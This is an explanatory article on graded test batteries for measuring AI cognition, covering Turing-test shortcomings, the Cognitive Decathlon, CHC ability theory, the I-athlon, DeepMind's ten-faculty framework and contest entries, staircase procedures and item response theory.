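# Graded baseline tests of machine cognition, from reading text to analogy

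## What a graded battery of baseline tests is

A graded battery is a set of tests, sorted by mental ability and ordered by difficulty, that researchers use to see how close an AI system has come to human performance and where it still fails. The easy tests cover things nearly every adult can do, such as reading a sign or adding two numbers. The hard ones require drawing an analogy or working out a rule from a few examples. Psychologists have long tested people this way. Computer scientists came to the idea partly out of frustration with tests that a machine can only pass or fail.

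### The trouble with one big test

The best-known pass-or-fail test is the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" In the version that became standard, an interrogator types questions to a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes.

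So the game yields a number as well as a verdict, but the number is a poor measure of progress. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people took part in games of this kind. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, as the human 73 percent of the time when its instructions gave it a persona to play, and 36 percent of the time when they did not. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable OpenAI model, 21 percent. These scores put ELIZA level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5's score roughly doubled with a change of instructions.

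Ben Bergen, who co-wrote the study, concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and he attributes the models' success to their making mistakes as a person would. Turing anticipated this when he wrote that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. A test of whether a system can add should instead give credit for the right answer.

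The game is even less useful for a system that is only partway to passing. Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) complain in *I-athlon* that it makes incremental progress hard to measure, because nobody knows how much weight each success or failure should carry in an unrestricted conversation. A program might handle small talk well and botch a simple sum, but its developers would learn only that it did not fool the judge.

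Replacing conversation with another grand challenge does not help much. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that in 1958 three prominent AI researchers thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. (Campbell, the third author of the I-athlon proposal, had been on the Deep Blue team.) In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) says that specialized systems need task-oriented evaluation, which checks how well they do their job, while general systems need ability-oriented evaluation, which looks for signs of what they can do or learn to do.

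*Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes a project that proposed to use techniques for measuring children's language to assign a conversational program an age or maturity level, in addition to judging it "intelligent" or "not intelligent". That level would rise as the program improved, but several tests would be needed to show which skills lagged behind. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) wrote that a suitable test should have a variety of difficulty levels and that any comprehensive measure of AI would probably require a battery of different tests.

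### A four-level example

Suppose a team writes a battery with four levels, puts twenty tasks in each, and sets the pass mark for each level at 18. At level 3, a typical task is to take the word LEMON, reverse it, delete the vowels and write the last remaining letter twice (NMLL). At level 4, a typical task is to say what PQR becomes if ABC becomes ABD (most people answer PQS). The team gives the battery to two AI systems and a hundred adults. All the figures are invented.

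| Level | Task | System A | System B | Adults (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read a printed word in a photo | 20 | 9 | 19.8 |
| 2 | Add two three-digit numbers | 20 | 20 | 19.0 |
| 3 | Follow a three-step rule | 14 | 18 | 18.4 |
| 4 | Complete a letter analogy | 6 | 13 | 15.6 |
| Total | | 60 | 60 | 72.8 |

Both systems score 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. System A passes the two easiest levels but does worse on the harder ones. System B fails the easiest level, passes the next two, and gets more than twice as many analogies right as A does. A's developers should therefore look at how it carries out instructions with several steps, while B's developers should look at how it processes images. B's failure at level 1 also makes it unsuitable for reading street signs.

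A more sophisticated summary number would not show where each system is weak either. Hernández-Orallo lists three common ways to reduce many results to one: the average, the best case and the worst case. If each level counts as one result, both systems average 75 percent and reach 100 percent at best. Their worst cases differ, at 30 percent for A and 45 percent for B, but the 45 percent figure doesn't show that B's weak spot is reading.

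The pass mark, which B narrowly met at level 3, deserves some suspicion. A system that gets 90 percent of such tasks right in the long run will score below 18 out of 20 about one time in three by chance.

### The basic terms

A *battery* here is a set of tests given together to people or machines. Each test targets a stated ability or level of difficulty. The four rows above make up a battery. A *level* is one step in the battery's difficulty, with its own tasks and pass mark, such as the twenty additions with their pass mark of 18.

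Tests also differ in whether developers have seen the tasks. A *baseline test* uses tasks or a format that developers know in advance, to check that a basic ability is present and track it over time. If the team published its twenty photos, level 1 would be a baseline test. A *held-out evaluation* uses tasks that developers have not seen, such as twenty new photos kept on the team's own computers, to judge whether the ability carries over to new cases. A high score on the published photos supports a weaker conclusion than a high score on the new ones, because the published photos or their answers may have ended up in the system's training data (contamination). A low score on the published photos is stronger evidence that the ability is missing, because contamination would usually raise the score.

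The last column of the table gives the *human reference score*, which is how well a described group of people did on the same tasks under the same conditions. For the hundred adults reading photos, it is 19.8 out of 20. Many sources call this a human baseline, which is easy to confuse with a baseline test. A task's *human viability* is the share of ordinary people who can do it correctly under the test's conditions. If 97 adults in 100 can read a blurred shop sign, the task's viability is 97 percent. If only 40 can, a machine's failure to read the sign doesn't show that it lacks a basic skill.

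A system's *floor* is what it does correctly every time, and its *ceiling* is the hardest thing it can do at least once. If a system always gets three-digit addition right and solves a letter analogy in one attempt out of ten, addition is its floor and the analogy is its ceiling. A test has *saturated* when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Level 2 has saturated for A and B, which both score 20.

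Even on very easy material, a model's ceiling (what it gets right at least some of the time) can be far above its floor (what it gets right every time). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some in text and some with images, arranged in families of four close variants. It scored each family in two ways on the same prompts. The lenient score requires only some success, while the strict score requires success every time, across repeated runs and across the variants. The top five models reached 100 percent on the lenient score and averaged 85.8 percent on the strict one. For twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lenient score was saturated, at 98.5 to 100 percent, while the strict score ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent.

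However, the 85.8 percent comes from a selected set of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the strict score on easy tasks picked at random would presumably be higher.

### Two ways of staging

Test-makers can arrange a battery by difficulty within one ability. For addition, that might mean two-digit sums, then three-digit sums, then long columns with a lot of carrying. Clark and Etzioni found a ready-made example in the New York State science exams for nine- and ten-year-olds. One question asks which part of a plant produces the seeds, which a program can look up. Another asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be best for a roller-skate race. A program that guesses from which words tend to occur together gets this wrong, because "sand" often appears near "surface" and "grass" near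 "race". To answer reliably, it has to combine two facts, that skating goes best on a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth. Look-up methods did well on part of the exam and then hit a limit, and researchers could learn more from where that limit fell than from a bare fail.

In the other arrangement, each test is meant to measure a different ability, and none has to be harder than the rest. Clinical intelligence tests work this way. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on decades of psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, which produced many tests that each isolate one ability. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, a critique of an earlier proposed battery for AI, Simpson and Twardy also want tests that separate the parts of cognition as clearly as possible.

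In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) divided the imitation test into six tasks: image captioning, word association, conversation, color estimation, object detection and predicting where attention will fall. They collected data from 636 people and 37 AI agents, and ran 72,191 Turing-like tests with human and AI judges. This gives six results instead of the single one from Turing's game, but each still measures resemblance to a person rather than correctness.

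Most real batteries combine the two arrangements. The invented one above does this badly because its difficulty and its abilities change together. When A fails level 4, the team cannot tell whether A lacks any grasp of analogy or these analogies are just too hard for it. A grid that tests each ability at several difficulties would fix this. Reading could progress from a printed word in good light to a word on a curved bottle and then a handwritten note, with similar progressions for addition, rules and analogies. The I-athlon proposal has this structure, since it rates every event on the same scale of four human levels and one superhuman level. Humanity's First Exam covers only the easy end of the grid, across 20 kinds of task.

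### Three uses that need different evidence

People run these batteries to find a missing skill, track progress, or support a claim of human-level performance. Results that are good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

To find a missing skill, a tester needs tasks that each require only one skill. Clark and Etzioni include a geometry problem that requires reading, interpreting a diagram and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Kelly and colleagues had the same problem with a pilot set of 500 prompts, where broad categories often led to prompts that mixed several skills. They divided the material into 23 narrow sub-abilities and wrote each new starting prompt to target just one. Human data is useful here mainly to confirm that the task is easy. Published tasks are acceptable, because failing a task the developers could have prepared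 for is, if anything, stronger evidence that the skill is missing.

Tracking progress requires keeping the same tasks (or others of equal difficulty), scoring, instructions, and software around the model. If a tester had run the imitation game on GPT-4.5 without a persona, and again a year later with one, the score would have risen from 36 to 73 percent with no change in the model. The test must also be hard enough that scores have room to rise. A published test can be used for years, though some of the rise in scores may come from practice on that test.

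A claim of human-level performance requires the most extensive testing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes held-out tasks of varied difficulty covering ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The result is a *cognitive profile*, which compares the system's score in each faculty with the distribution of human scores. Under this framework, a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each faculty. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures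 the full range of human ability.

Not everyone accepts such a strict standard. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* reports on an article in *Nature* which argues that AI already has human-level general intelligence. The article sorts the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: school exams and adequate conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal results in international olympiads; and superhuman performance. It argues that requiring the top tier is unfair, since no person meets it. ZDNet Korea contrasts this with a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of the researchers who answered doubted that simply making AI bigger would bring it to human level. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the survey question was about a method, not what existing systems can do.

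The main disagreement is over how much a gap in one ability matters. The *Nature* article argues that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor every ability. If a system read photos as badly as B does but outscored most adults at everything else, Burnell and colleagues would count its poor perception as a significant weakness. Under the *Nature* argument, the same gap would not necessarily disqualify the system from being generally intelligent.

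## Choosing which mental abilities to test

A battery can expose weaknesses only in the abilities it tests. If the invented battery above had no photos, system B would pass two of the three remaining levels, and its results wouldn't show that it can't read a street sign. Test-makers have borrowed their lists of abilities from child development, theories of human intelligence, athletics and cognitive science. All of these lists start from what people can do, and it is far from certain that a machine's abilities divide up in the same way.

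### Starting from a two-year-old

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a program called Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) to build agents that could learn and be taught like a human. Mueller's *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008) describes the Cognitive Decathlon, a battery of tests he helped design for the program.

Mueller treats Turing's test as three choices: what behavior to compare, whom the machine has to match, and how closely. A designer can make the test easier by relaxing any of them. The target might be a chess grandmaster, a typical adult, a toddler or an animal. The machine might only have to do the task as well as the target does (competence), or it might also have to show the same broad patterns of errors and timing (resemblance). A stricter standard, verisimilitude, requires results that nobody could pick out from a set of human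 ones. The decathlon's designers chose a two-year-old as the target. They required competence at first and planned to add resemblance later.

Small children's abilities are a practical choice because psychologists already have checklists of them. According to the checklist Mueller cites, a typical 24-month-old says at least 50 words, makes sentences of two or three words, builds towers and finds hidden objects. Such a list is manageable and includes seeing, moving and handling things, which written exams leave out.

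Despite its name, the decathlon has 23 tasks, in six groups: vision, search and navigation, manual control, knowledge learning, language, and simple motor control. The tasks in some groups are graded by difficulty. In the vision group, the agent looks at two objects and decides whether they are the same. At first both face the same way and any difference is in color, texture or shape, which Mueller expects even poor vision systems to handle. Next, the objects have the same shape but can differ in size, and the agent has to work out whether one is bigger or just closer. Then the tester rotates the objects. In the hardest version, the agent compares two short repeating events, such as an object bouncing.

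The first task in the search series is to say whether a target light is in view. In later tasks, the agent has to reach the light around obstacles, visit several lights by an efficient route, and find a light hidden in one of several places without checking the same place repeatedly. In the last task, some hiding places are more likely than others and the odds may change midway, so the agent has to learn where to look and notice when that stops working.

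The age label is loose, since a two-year-old would probably do poorly at two of the tasks. One is visiting several lights efficiently, a version of the traveling salesman problem for which Mueller's human standard is a route about 5 percent longer than the shortest possible. The other is the final search task, which he models on a gambling game from research into damage to the front of the brain. A deeper problem is that the order in which children acquire skills reflects human bodies and brains. Children can recognize a dog years before they can do long division, while computers acquired these abilities in the reverse order.

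Nobody found out how well the series would work on machines. DARPA funded only the design phase, and Mueller writes in *The Cognitive Decathlon* (2010) that the program ended before his team could implement the tests. He later made many of them available in PEBL, a software package for running psychology experiments.

### Starting from a theory of intelligence

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC, is named after three psychologists and is based on factor analysis, in which researchers give many different tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who recall digits well also tend to recall lists of words well, but neither score predicts how well they rotate a shape in their heads, researchers infer that one ability underlies the two recall tests and another underlies the rotation test. Carroll reviewed about 1,500 studies in this way and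 arrived at eight broad abilities, while Horn and Cattell had ten. The merged version that Simpson and Twardy use has ten broad abilities, each covering 2 to 14 narrower ones. *A Definition of AGI* also bases its score on this model.

Simpson and Twardy labeled each task in the decathlon with the CHC abilities they thought it measured. The table below shows the number of labels for each ability. A task can count toward several abilities. They marked two of the eight short-term memory labels as doubtful.

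| Broad ability | What it covers | Decathlon tasks (of 23) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual processing | Recognizing shapes, spatial orientation | 14 |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Putting information into memory and getting it back | 11 |
| Short-term memory | Holding information for a few seconds | 8 |
| Crystallized intelligence | Acquired knowledge | 5 |
| Processing speed | Working quickly and attentively for a few minutes | 4 |
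| Fluid intelligence | Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 2 |
| Auditory processing | Analyzing patterns in sound | Only via spoken instructions |
| Reading and writing | Basic written comprehension and expression | 0 |
| Quantitative knowledge | Mainly arithmetic | 0 |
| Decision and reaction time | Responding within seconds or less | 0 |

They recommended adding tests of five abilities: the three with no tasks, plus fluid intelligence and processing speed, which the decathlon measures only in tasks that also draw on something else. The battery is aimed at two-year-olds, so it understandably leaves out reading, writing and arithmetic, but this means a system could pass every task without being able to read a sign or add two numbers.

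A battery whose only test of acquired knowledge is a vocabulary quiz measures only vocabulary. The remedy, taken from clinical testing, is that each broad ability should have at least two independent tests, preferably of narrow abilities that have little to do with each other. For fluid intelligence, one test could require reasoning step by step from given rules and another inferring a rule from examples.

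Using an existing IQ test would have been simpler, and the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord had proposed giving machines a standard one, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Simpson and Twardy object that such tests cover only two or three of the ten abilities. Their best evidence is a 960-line program that Sanghi and Dowe described in 2003. It reached average human scores on several IQ tests, earning its points on arithmetic, logic and pattern questions rather than on language. It did badly on three other tests, scoring 59, 84 and 60 (the human average is about 100), and its creators did not try it on the Wechsler scale.

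An IQ test can use a small sample of questions because people who are good at number series tend to have other skills that the test leaves out. Sanghi and Dowe's program was good at number series but lacked those other skills, and nobody would say it was as intelligent as an average adult. A short test that works well on people can therefore badly overrate a machine. Covering all ten abilities is partly a defense against this.

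A good theory can still leave out some abilities. Simpson and Twardy acknowledge that CHC does not directly cover attention or causal understanding. Emergency responders also value "problem sensitivity", the ability to notice that a problem exists, but Simpson and Twardy couldn't find a suitable test for it.

### Starting from events

Adams and colleagues modeled their I-athlon on the Olympic decathlon and chose events without committing to any theory of intelligence. They list 21 candidate events. Some are familiar from AI research, such as image understanding, language translation and planning. Others are broader. In the initiative event, a system has to organize agents with different abilities, goals and attitudes to achieve something together. In the imagination event, it has to invent a plausible scenario from a given set of objects and characters, and it scores higher for richer interactions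 among them.

One advantage of this approach is that an event is concrete enough to build. For video understanding, a generator could shuffle the frames of a video for the system to put back in order, adding noise to make the task harder. Another advantage is that the list can include things people care about, such as creativity, even if psychologists haven't agreed on what they are.

But there is nothing to check a list drawn up this way against. Adams and colleagues say that their dimensions are at different levels of abstraction and that some depend on others, and they don't claim complete coverage. About nine of the 21 events involve interpreting or producing images, diagrams, video, sound or language, while no event is a dedicated test of memory, attention or arithmetic. Adams and colleagues want the total across events to matter more than any single result, so nine overlapping events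 could give one family of skills a large share of the score. They say that events should not all count equally, but expect it to be hard to agree on the weights.

Their main worry is what they call a switch system, a set of narrow programs, each built for one event, with a switch that picks the right one. Such a system could win a medal in every event without having any general ability. A switch system is easy to build if each event tests only one dimension. So they propose that each event should require proficiency in a few dimensions together, and that the output of one event might serve as the input to another.

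Using events that mix several abilities conflicts with Simpson and Twardy's preference for tests that each isolate one. Mixed events make failures harder to diagnose, but a collection of specialist programs can pass a battery of isolated tests. Simpson and Twardy also saw this danger and suggested, among other things, switching a person back and forth between two tasks, so that they have to remember the demands of one while doing the other. That is hard for people, but separate programs could each keep their place in their own task, so a system that switches between specialist programs could probably still pass if it knew both tasks in advance.

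Mueller's team took the better approach of using both sorts of test. Alongside the decathlon's small tasks, they designed "challenge scenarios" that required many abilities at once, and they wanted a single flexible system to do all of them. The small tasks would show where a system was weak, while the scenarios tested whether its parts worked together.

Today it is less clear that having separate parts should count against a system. Burnell and colleagues point out that the human brain also has specialized modules, and they recommend evaluating an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. On this view, the only problem with a switch system is that it can't do tasks its builders didn't foresee, and testing it on new tasks would reveal this however the system works inside.

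### Starting from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic:

- Perception: taking in and processing sensory information, which for AI systems includes text.
- Generation: producing text, speech or actions.
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
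- Memory: storing information and retrieving it over time.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: knowing one's own abilities and limits, and monitoring one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks or ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic eight. Social cognition, for instance, requires perception to read a facial expression and reasoning to work out what it means. The composites serve the same purpose in this list as the challenge scenarios did in Mueller's.

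Burnell and colleagues' list differs from CHC in ways that suit machines. They leave out speed, which takes up two of CHC's ten places, because an AI system's speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. They suggest measuring it across all the faculties instead. They regard CHC's division between short-term and long-term memory as specific to the human brain, and divide memory mainly by what it holds: facts, events, skills and intentions. They also leave out creativity, which the I-athlon includes, because they consider judging the quality of a new idea too subjective, but they would test related abilities such as cognitive flexibility.

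A broad list also shows where tests are missing. Burnell and colleagues found useful existing tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, they announced a contest to fill these gaps and added executive functions as a fifth ability to test. Google DeepMind ran the contest with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants had about a month to compete for $200,000 in prizes, half for the best two entries on each of the five abilities and half for four overall winners.

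One of the winning entries on executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. Its co-creator, zxsimon, explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that the rules should be trivial, so that skill at the game doesn't matter, and that there should be one clear winning strategy that corresponds to the ability being tested. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, put five days into a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

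In the battle games, two teams of three creatures fight, and the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found an ideal matchup on its third turn, then spent its next turns confirming that the alternatives were worse. It settled on a plan at around turn 13, just as the game reversed the matchups, and didn't look for new matchups. Five human testers found the games quite trivial.

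These examples show what a targeted test can reveal, but also how hard it is to isolate an ability. zxsimon attributes the Qwen model's loss to both poor working memory and poor flexibility. DeepMind lists both under executive functions, so the failure falls under the right faculty, but a developer would still not know which of the two to work on. Some models also did worse because they reasoned at length and second-guessed themselves, which might be a habit from training rather than a lack of ability.

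zxsimon's team also entered the metacognition track, where the obvious test is to ask a model how confident it is. The trouble is that a model may have learned to report sensible confidence levels without using them when it acts. zxsimon's idea was to infer confidence from bets. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $3, and declining to answer costs nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering gains p − 3(1 − p) dollars on average, or 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model that answers is betting as though it is more than 75 percent sure, whatever confidence it reports. This works only if the model is trying to maximize its average winnings and doesn't mind risk. A cautious model would decline some questions that it was 80 percent sure of, and a tester would underestimate its confidence.

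Less is clear about the overall winners. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one top prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty. The piece also reports that commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that AI had plainly written another winning entry. Even if they were right, a test of attention written by AI would still be useful if it measured attention, which judges can't establish by reading the entry.

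### Do human categories fit machines?

The factors in the CHC model describe how people differ from one another. People have similar brains and, within a country, fairly similar schooling. Under those conditions certain skills are correlated, but they won't necessarily be correlated in machines.

Some of Simpson and Twardy's own examples suggest that a test can be hard for people but easy for a program. In the continuous memory test, numbers appear one after another, and the person has to say whether a second number on the screen matches the one shown several places back. This puts a heavy load on a person's working memory, but Simpson and Twardy note that it would be easy for a special-purpose program, which can store the list. A perfect score would not show whether the program had the other abilities that psychologists include in working memory, such as rotating an image mentally.

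In the Stroop test, people name the color in which a word is printed. They slow down and make mistakes when the word is the name of a different color. Simpson and Twardy expected few machines to show this effect, but they also cite a simple neural network that did, provided it was trained more on reading words than on naming colors. Practice also matters in people. In human experiments, enough practice at naming shapes could reverse which task interfered with which. The effect therefore seems to come largely from practice, and a machine with a similar history of practice can share it. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may resemble people in more ways than their hardware would suggest, though they have also practiced some things far more than any person and others hardly at all.

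Burnell and colleagues accept that the fit is imperfect. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems, which probably also have processes that people lack. Text is their clearest example. People read by sight or touch, while a language model receives text directly, in chunks that may be longer than a letter. It can understand a long document and still have trouble spelling a word in it. In people, reading depends on recognizing letters, so someone designing tests from human cognition alone would never expect to find the harder skill without the easier one.

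They try to avoid the problem by testing what a system can do and ignoring how it does it. That is enough to describe a system. If it scores below most adults on a planning test, it is worse than most adults at that test, whatever goes on inside. But it is not enough to predict real-world performance. zxsimon observes that decades of research connect people's test scores with their professional success, while little comparable evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

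Researchers could directly check whether human categories of mental ability fit machines by giving a wide range of tests to many AI models and seeing which scores rise and fall together, as psychologists did with people. If tests of planning and impulse control formed one cluster and tests of memory another, that would support the human categories. If planning scores instead tracked coding scores and were only weakly related to impulse control, "executive functions" would be a poor label for anything in a machine. Burnell and colleagues offer their ten faculties as a hypothesis, and their framework does not include such an analysis.

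*Prajna-Bench* (2026), another contest entry, measures metacognition and gave seven models 100 items each. Overall scores ran from 0.30 for Gemma-3-27B, a small open model from Google, to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separate scores for three parts of the test put the seven models in exactly the same order, as one would expect if the parts all measured the same thing. A fourth part ranked them differently, with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was fifth overall, in second place. Seven models are far too few to identify factors, and the part-scores are approximate, but the pattern suggests that the four parts may measure fewer than four abilities, even though each has its own label.

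Even with hundreds of models, the results would be hard to interpret. Many models are larger or smaller versions of each other, or learned from much the same text, so they are not independent as hundreds of strangers would be. Newer and larger models also tend to do better on almost everything, which alone would make most scores rise together. This could look like a single general ability when the common cause was the amount of computing power used in training. Training a model heavily on one type of puzzle would have the opposite effect, separating two scores that would otherwise have stayed close.

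Until such studies settle the matter, a rule like Simpson and Twardy's minimum of two tests per broad ability is safer for people than for machines. Two tests are enough for a person because a century of data shows which other abilities tend to accompany good scores on them. A battery for machines should separately test each narrow ability that users plan to rely on. If users need a system to read prices off a label and add them, a test of one skill can't replace a test of the other.

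## Ordering tasks from easy to hard

Once a team has chosen which abilities to test, it has to write tasks of varying difficulty for each one. In the invented battery above, each level tests a different ability, so a system that gets stuck at level 3 hasn't reached the limit of any particular ability. On a better scale, each step up requires more of the same ability, and the steps are about the same size. Test-makers have set difficulty by changing a setting in a program that writes the tasks, using the levels of school exams, timing skilled people on the tasks, and rating each task's mental demands.

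### Task generators

The easiest way to make a task harder is often to change one number, such as the number of steps. The LEMON task at level 3 has three steps, and a program called a task generator could write similar tasks with five or ten.

Adams and colleagues wanted a generator for every event in the I-athlon, modeled on the CAPTCHA, the warped text that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. A CAPTCHA program can make any number of images, and its designers set the warping so that most people could read the text but machines of the time could not. An I-athlon generator would keep one scenario and vary how much information the contestant gets or how noisy it is. In a planning event, the contestant might have to build a tower of a certain height from as few blocks as possible, and the generator could vary the number and shape of the blocks and add wind or earthquakes.

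Each generator would start from a seed, a number that fixes all of its random choices. For example, seed 4071 would always produce the same eleven blocks in the same places. Two research groups could give rival systems an identical test by agreeing on a seed, and a new seed would produce a test that no system had taken.

Large numbers of people would take the I-athlon's tests, probably using phone apps, to set its four human levels. The fifth, superhuman level would start at a set factor above the fourth. The builders of each event would decide how its raw scores map to the levels. Results from different events may be hard to compare even though they share a scale, because Adams and colleagues let the levels stand for ages in some events and for expertise in others. A step from level two to level three could mean a few years of growing up in one event and professional training in another.

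Test-makers also need to check that the feature they vary to make a task harder actually does so. Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number* (2022), analyzed how 68 AI agents did on 99 simple tasks in a virtual arena, where the agent had to fetch a reward. They expected an agent to do worse if the reward was small, far away or behind it, and expected the reward's color and whether it was on the left or right to make no difference. The average results across all agents roughly matched these expectations, but the effects were weak, with a correlation of only −0.20 between distance and success. Distant rewards also tended to be behind the agent (a correlation of 0.66), so a "far away" level built from these tasks would partly have tested turning around. Left and right did matter for one agent, Sparklemotion, which could fetch rewards on its left fairly well but not those on its right.

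### The staircase procedure

If a tester can reliably adjust a task's difficulty, a staircase procedure can find a system's limit without running every level in full. Each right answer makes the next task one step harder, and each wrong answer makes it one step easier. Suppose a system has to repeat a string of digits backwards, starting with three digits. It gets 3, 4 and 5 digits right, 6 wrong, 5 right, 6 wrong, 5 wrong and 4 right. The staircase changed direction at 6, 5, 6 and 4. The average of these turning points, 5.25, is a first estimate of the length at which the system is right half the time. The procedure settles around that length because steps up and steps down are equally common there.

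Simpson and Twardy recommend adding a staircase, which adjusts difficulty according to the answers so far, to almost all of the tests they discuss. One is the Manikin test, which shows a vehicle with a man on one side and a woman on the other. The test-taker has to say whether one of them is to the vehicle's left or right. Simpson and Twardy suggest shortening the time limit until half the answers are wrong. But someone who guesses also gets half of them wrong, so a tester using that target can't tell a slow system from one that is guessing. The tester could instead make the task harder only after two right answers in a row, and easier after any wrong one. The difficulty then settles where the chance of two right answers in a row is one half, so the chance of each is about 71 percent (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5).

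A staircase needs a supply of new tasks because many models answer the same question the same way every time. It also relies on success falling steadily as the difficulty setting increases. If a system failed at three digits but could handle nine, the staircase would never reach nine.

### School grades

School exams are already ordered from easy to hard by grade. Clark and Etzioni preferred them to artificial tests because they are a natural sample of problems, the public understands them, and their variety makes it hard to find one trick that answers everything. Aristo, a program built by their institute, scored 75 percent on fourth-grade New York science exams, 63 percent on eighth-grade exams and 41 percent on twelfth-grade exams, none of which it had seen before. These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and 45 to 65 percent of the questions on these exams depend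 on a diagram.

The exams were harder for Aristo at higher grades, but the steps between them were unequal. Most of the questions had four options, so pure guessing would score about 25 percent. Assuming Aristo guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, it could answer about 67 percent of the fourth-grade questions, 51 percent of the eighth-grade ones and 21 percent of the twelfth-grade ones. That share fell nearly twice as much from eighth to twelfth grade as from fourth to eighth. Grade is also an imprecise measure of difficulty. On fourth-grade questions from several states, Aristo scored 65 percent, closer to its result on New York's eighth-grade exam than on the fourth-grade one.

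The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised the more basic objection that people write exams for people, so they leave out whatever everyone knows. No exam asks whether you can fit a watermelon into a bag by folding it. Clark and Etzioni reply that many questions need such knowledge indirectly. One asks what a student can tell about smooth objects by reaching into a bag without looking. To answer "shape" and reject "color", a program has to know what touch can detect. That is true, but a program could also get this question wrong for other reasons, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that it lacks a particular piece of common sense. A battery that uses school exams for its middle levels still needs easier levels written for machines.

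### Item response theory

None of this gives the size of a step. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that many large exams use, puts test-takers and tasks on a single scale. Each system has an ability *a*, each task has a difficulty *d*, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is one half. For a system with an ability of 1, the formula gives:

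| Difficulty *d* | a − d | exp(−(a − d)) | Chance of a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 3 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 7.39 | 12% |

Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.718, for every system and anywhere on the scale. The drop in percentage points varies. For the system in the table, raising the difficulty from −2 to −1 lowers the chance of success from 95 to 88 percent, while raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the chance from 73 to 50 percent.

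The formula also works in reverse, because the natural logarithm of the odds equals a − d. Suppose two systems each make 100 attempts at three kinds of task, with these invented results:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System X | 88 | 73 | 50 |
| System Y | 73 | 50 | 27 |

The logarithms of the odds are close to 2, 1 and 0 for X, and 1, 0 and −1 for Y. X is one unit ahead on every task, so its ability is one unit higher. Each task is one unit harder than the one before. The odds depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the analyst can put zero anywhere on the scale. If the average difficulty is set to zero, the tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, X has an ability of 1, and Y has an ability of 0.

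In real tables, a system may try each task only once, and one success in one attempt gives infinite odds. Analysts therefore look for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of results most probable. With this formula, those values make each system's expected number of right answers equal its actual number, and do the same for each task. For example, a system might try the four tasks in the first table and get two right. If its ability were 1, its expected score would be 0.95 + 0.73 + 0.50 + 0.12 = 2.30, which is too high. An ability of 0.5 gives 0.92 + 0.62 + 0.38 + 0.08 = 2.00, so the estimate is 0.5. Analysts adjust all the abilities in this way, then all the difficulties, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

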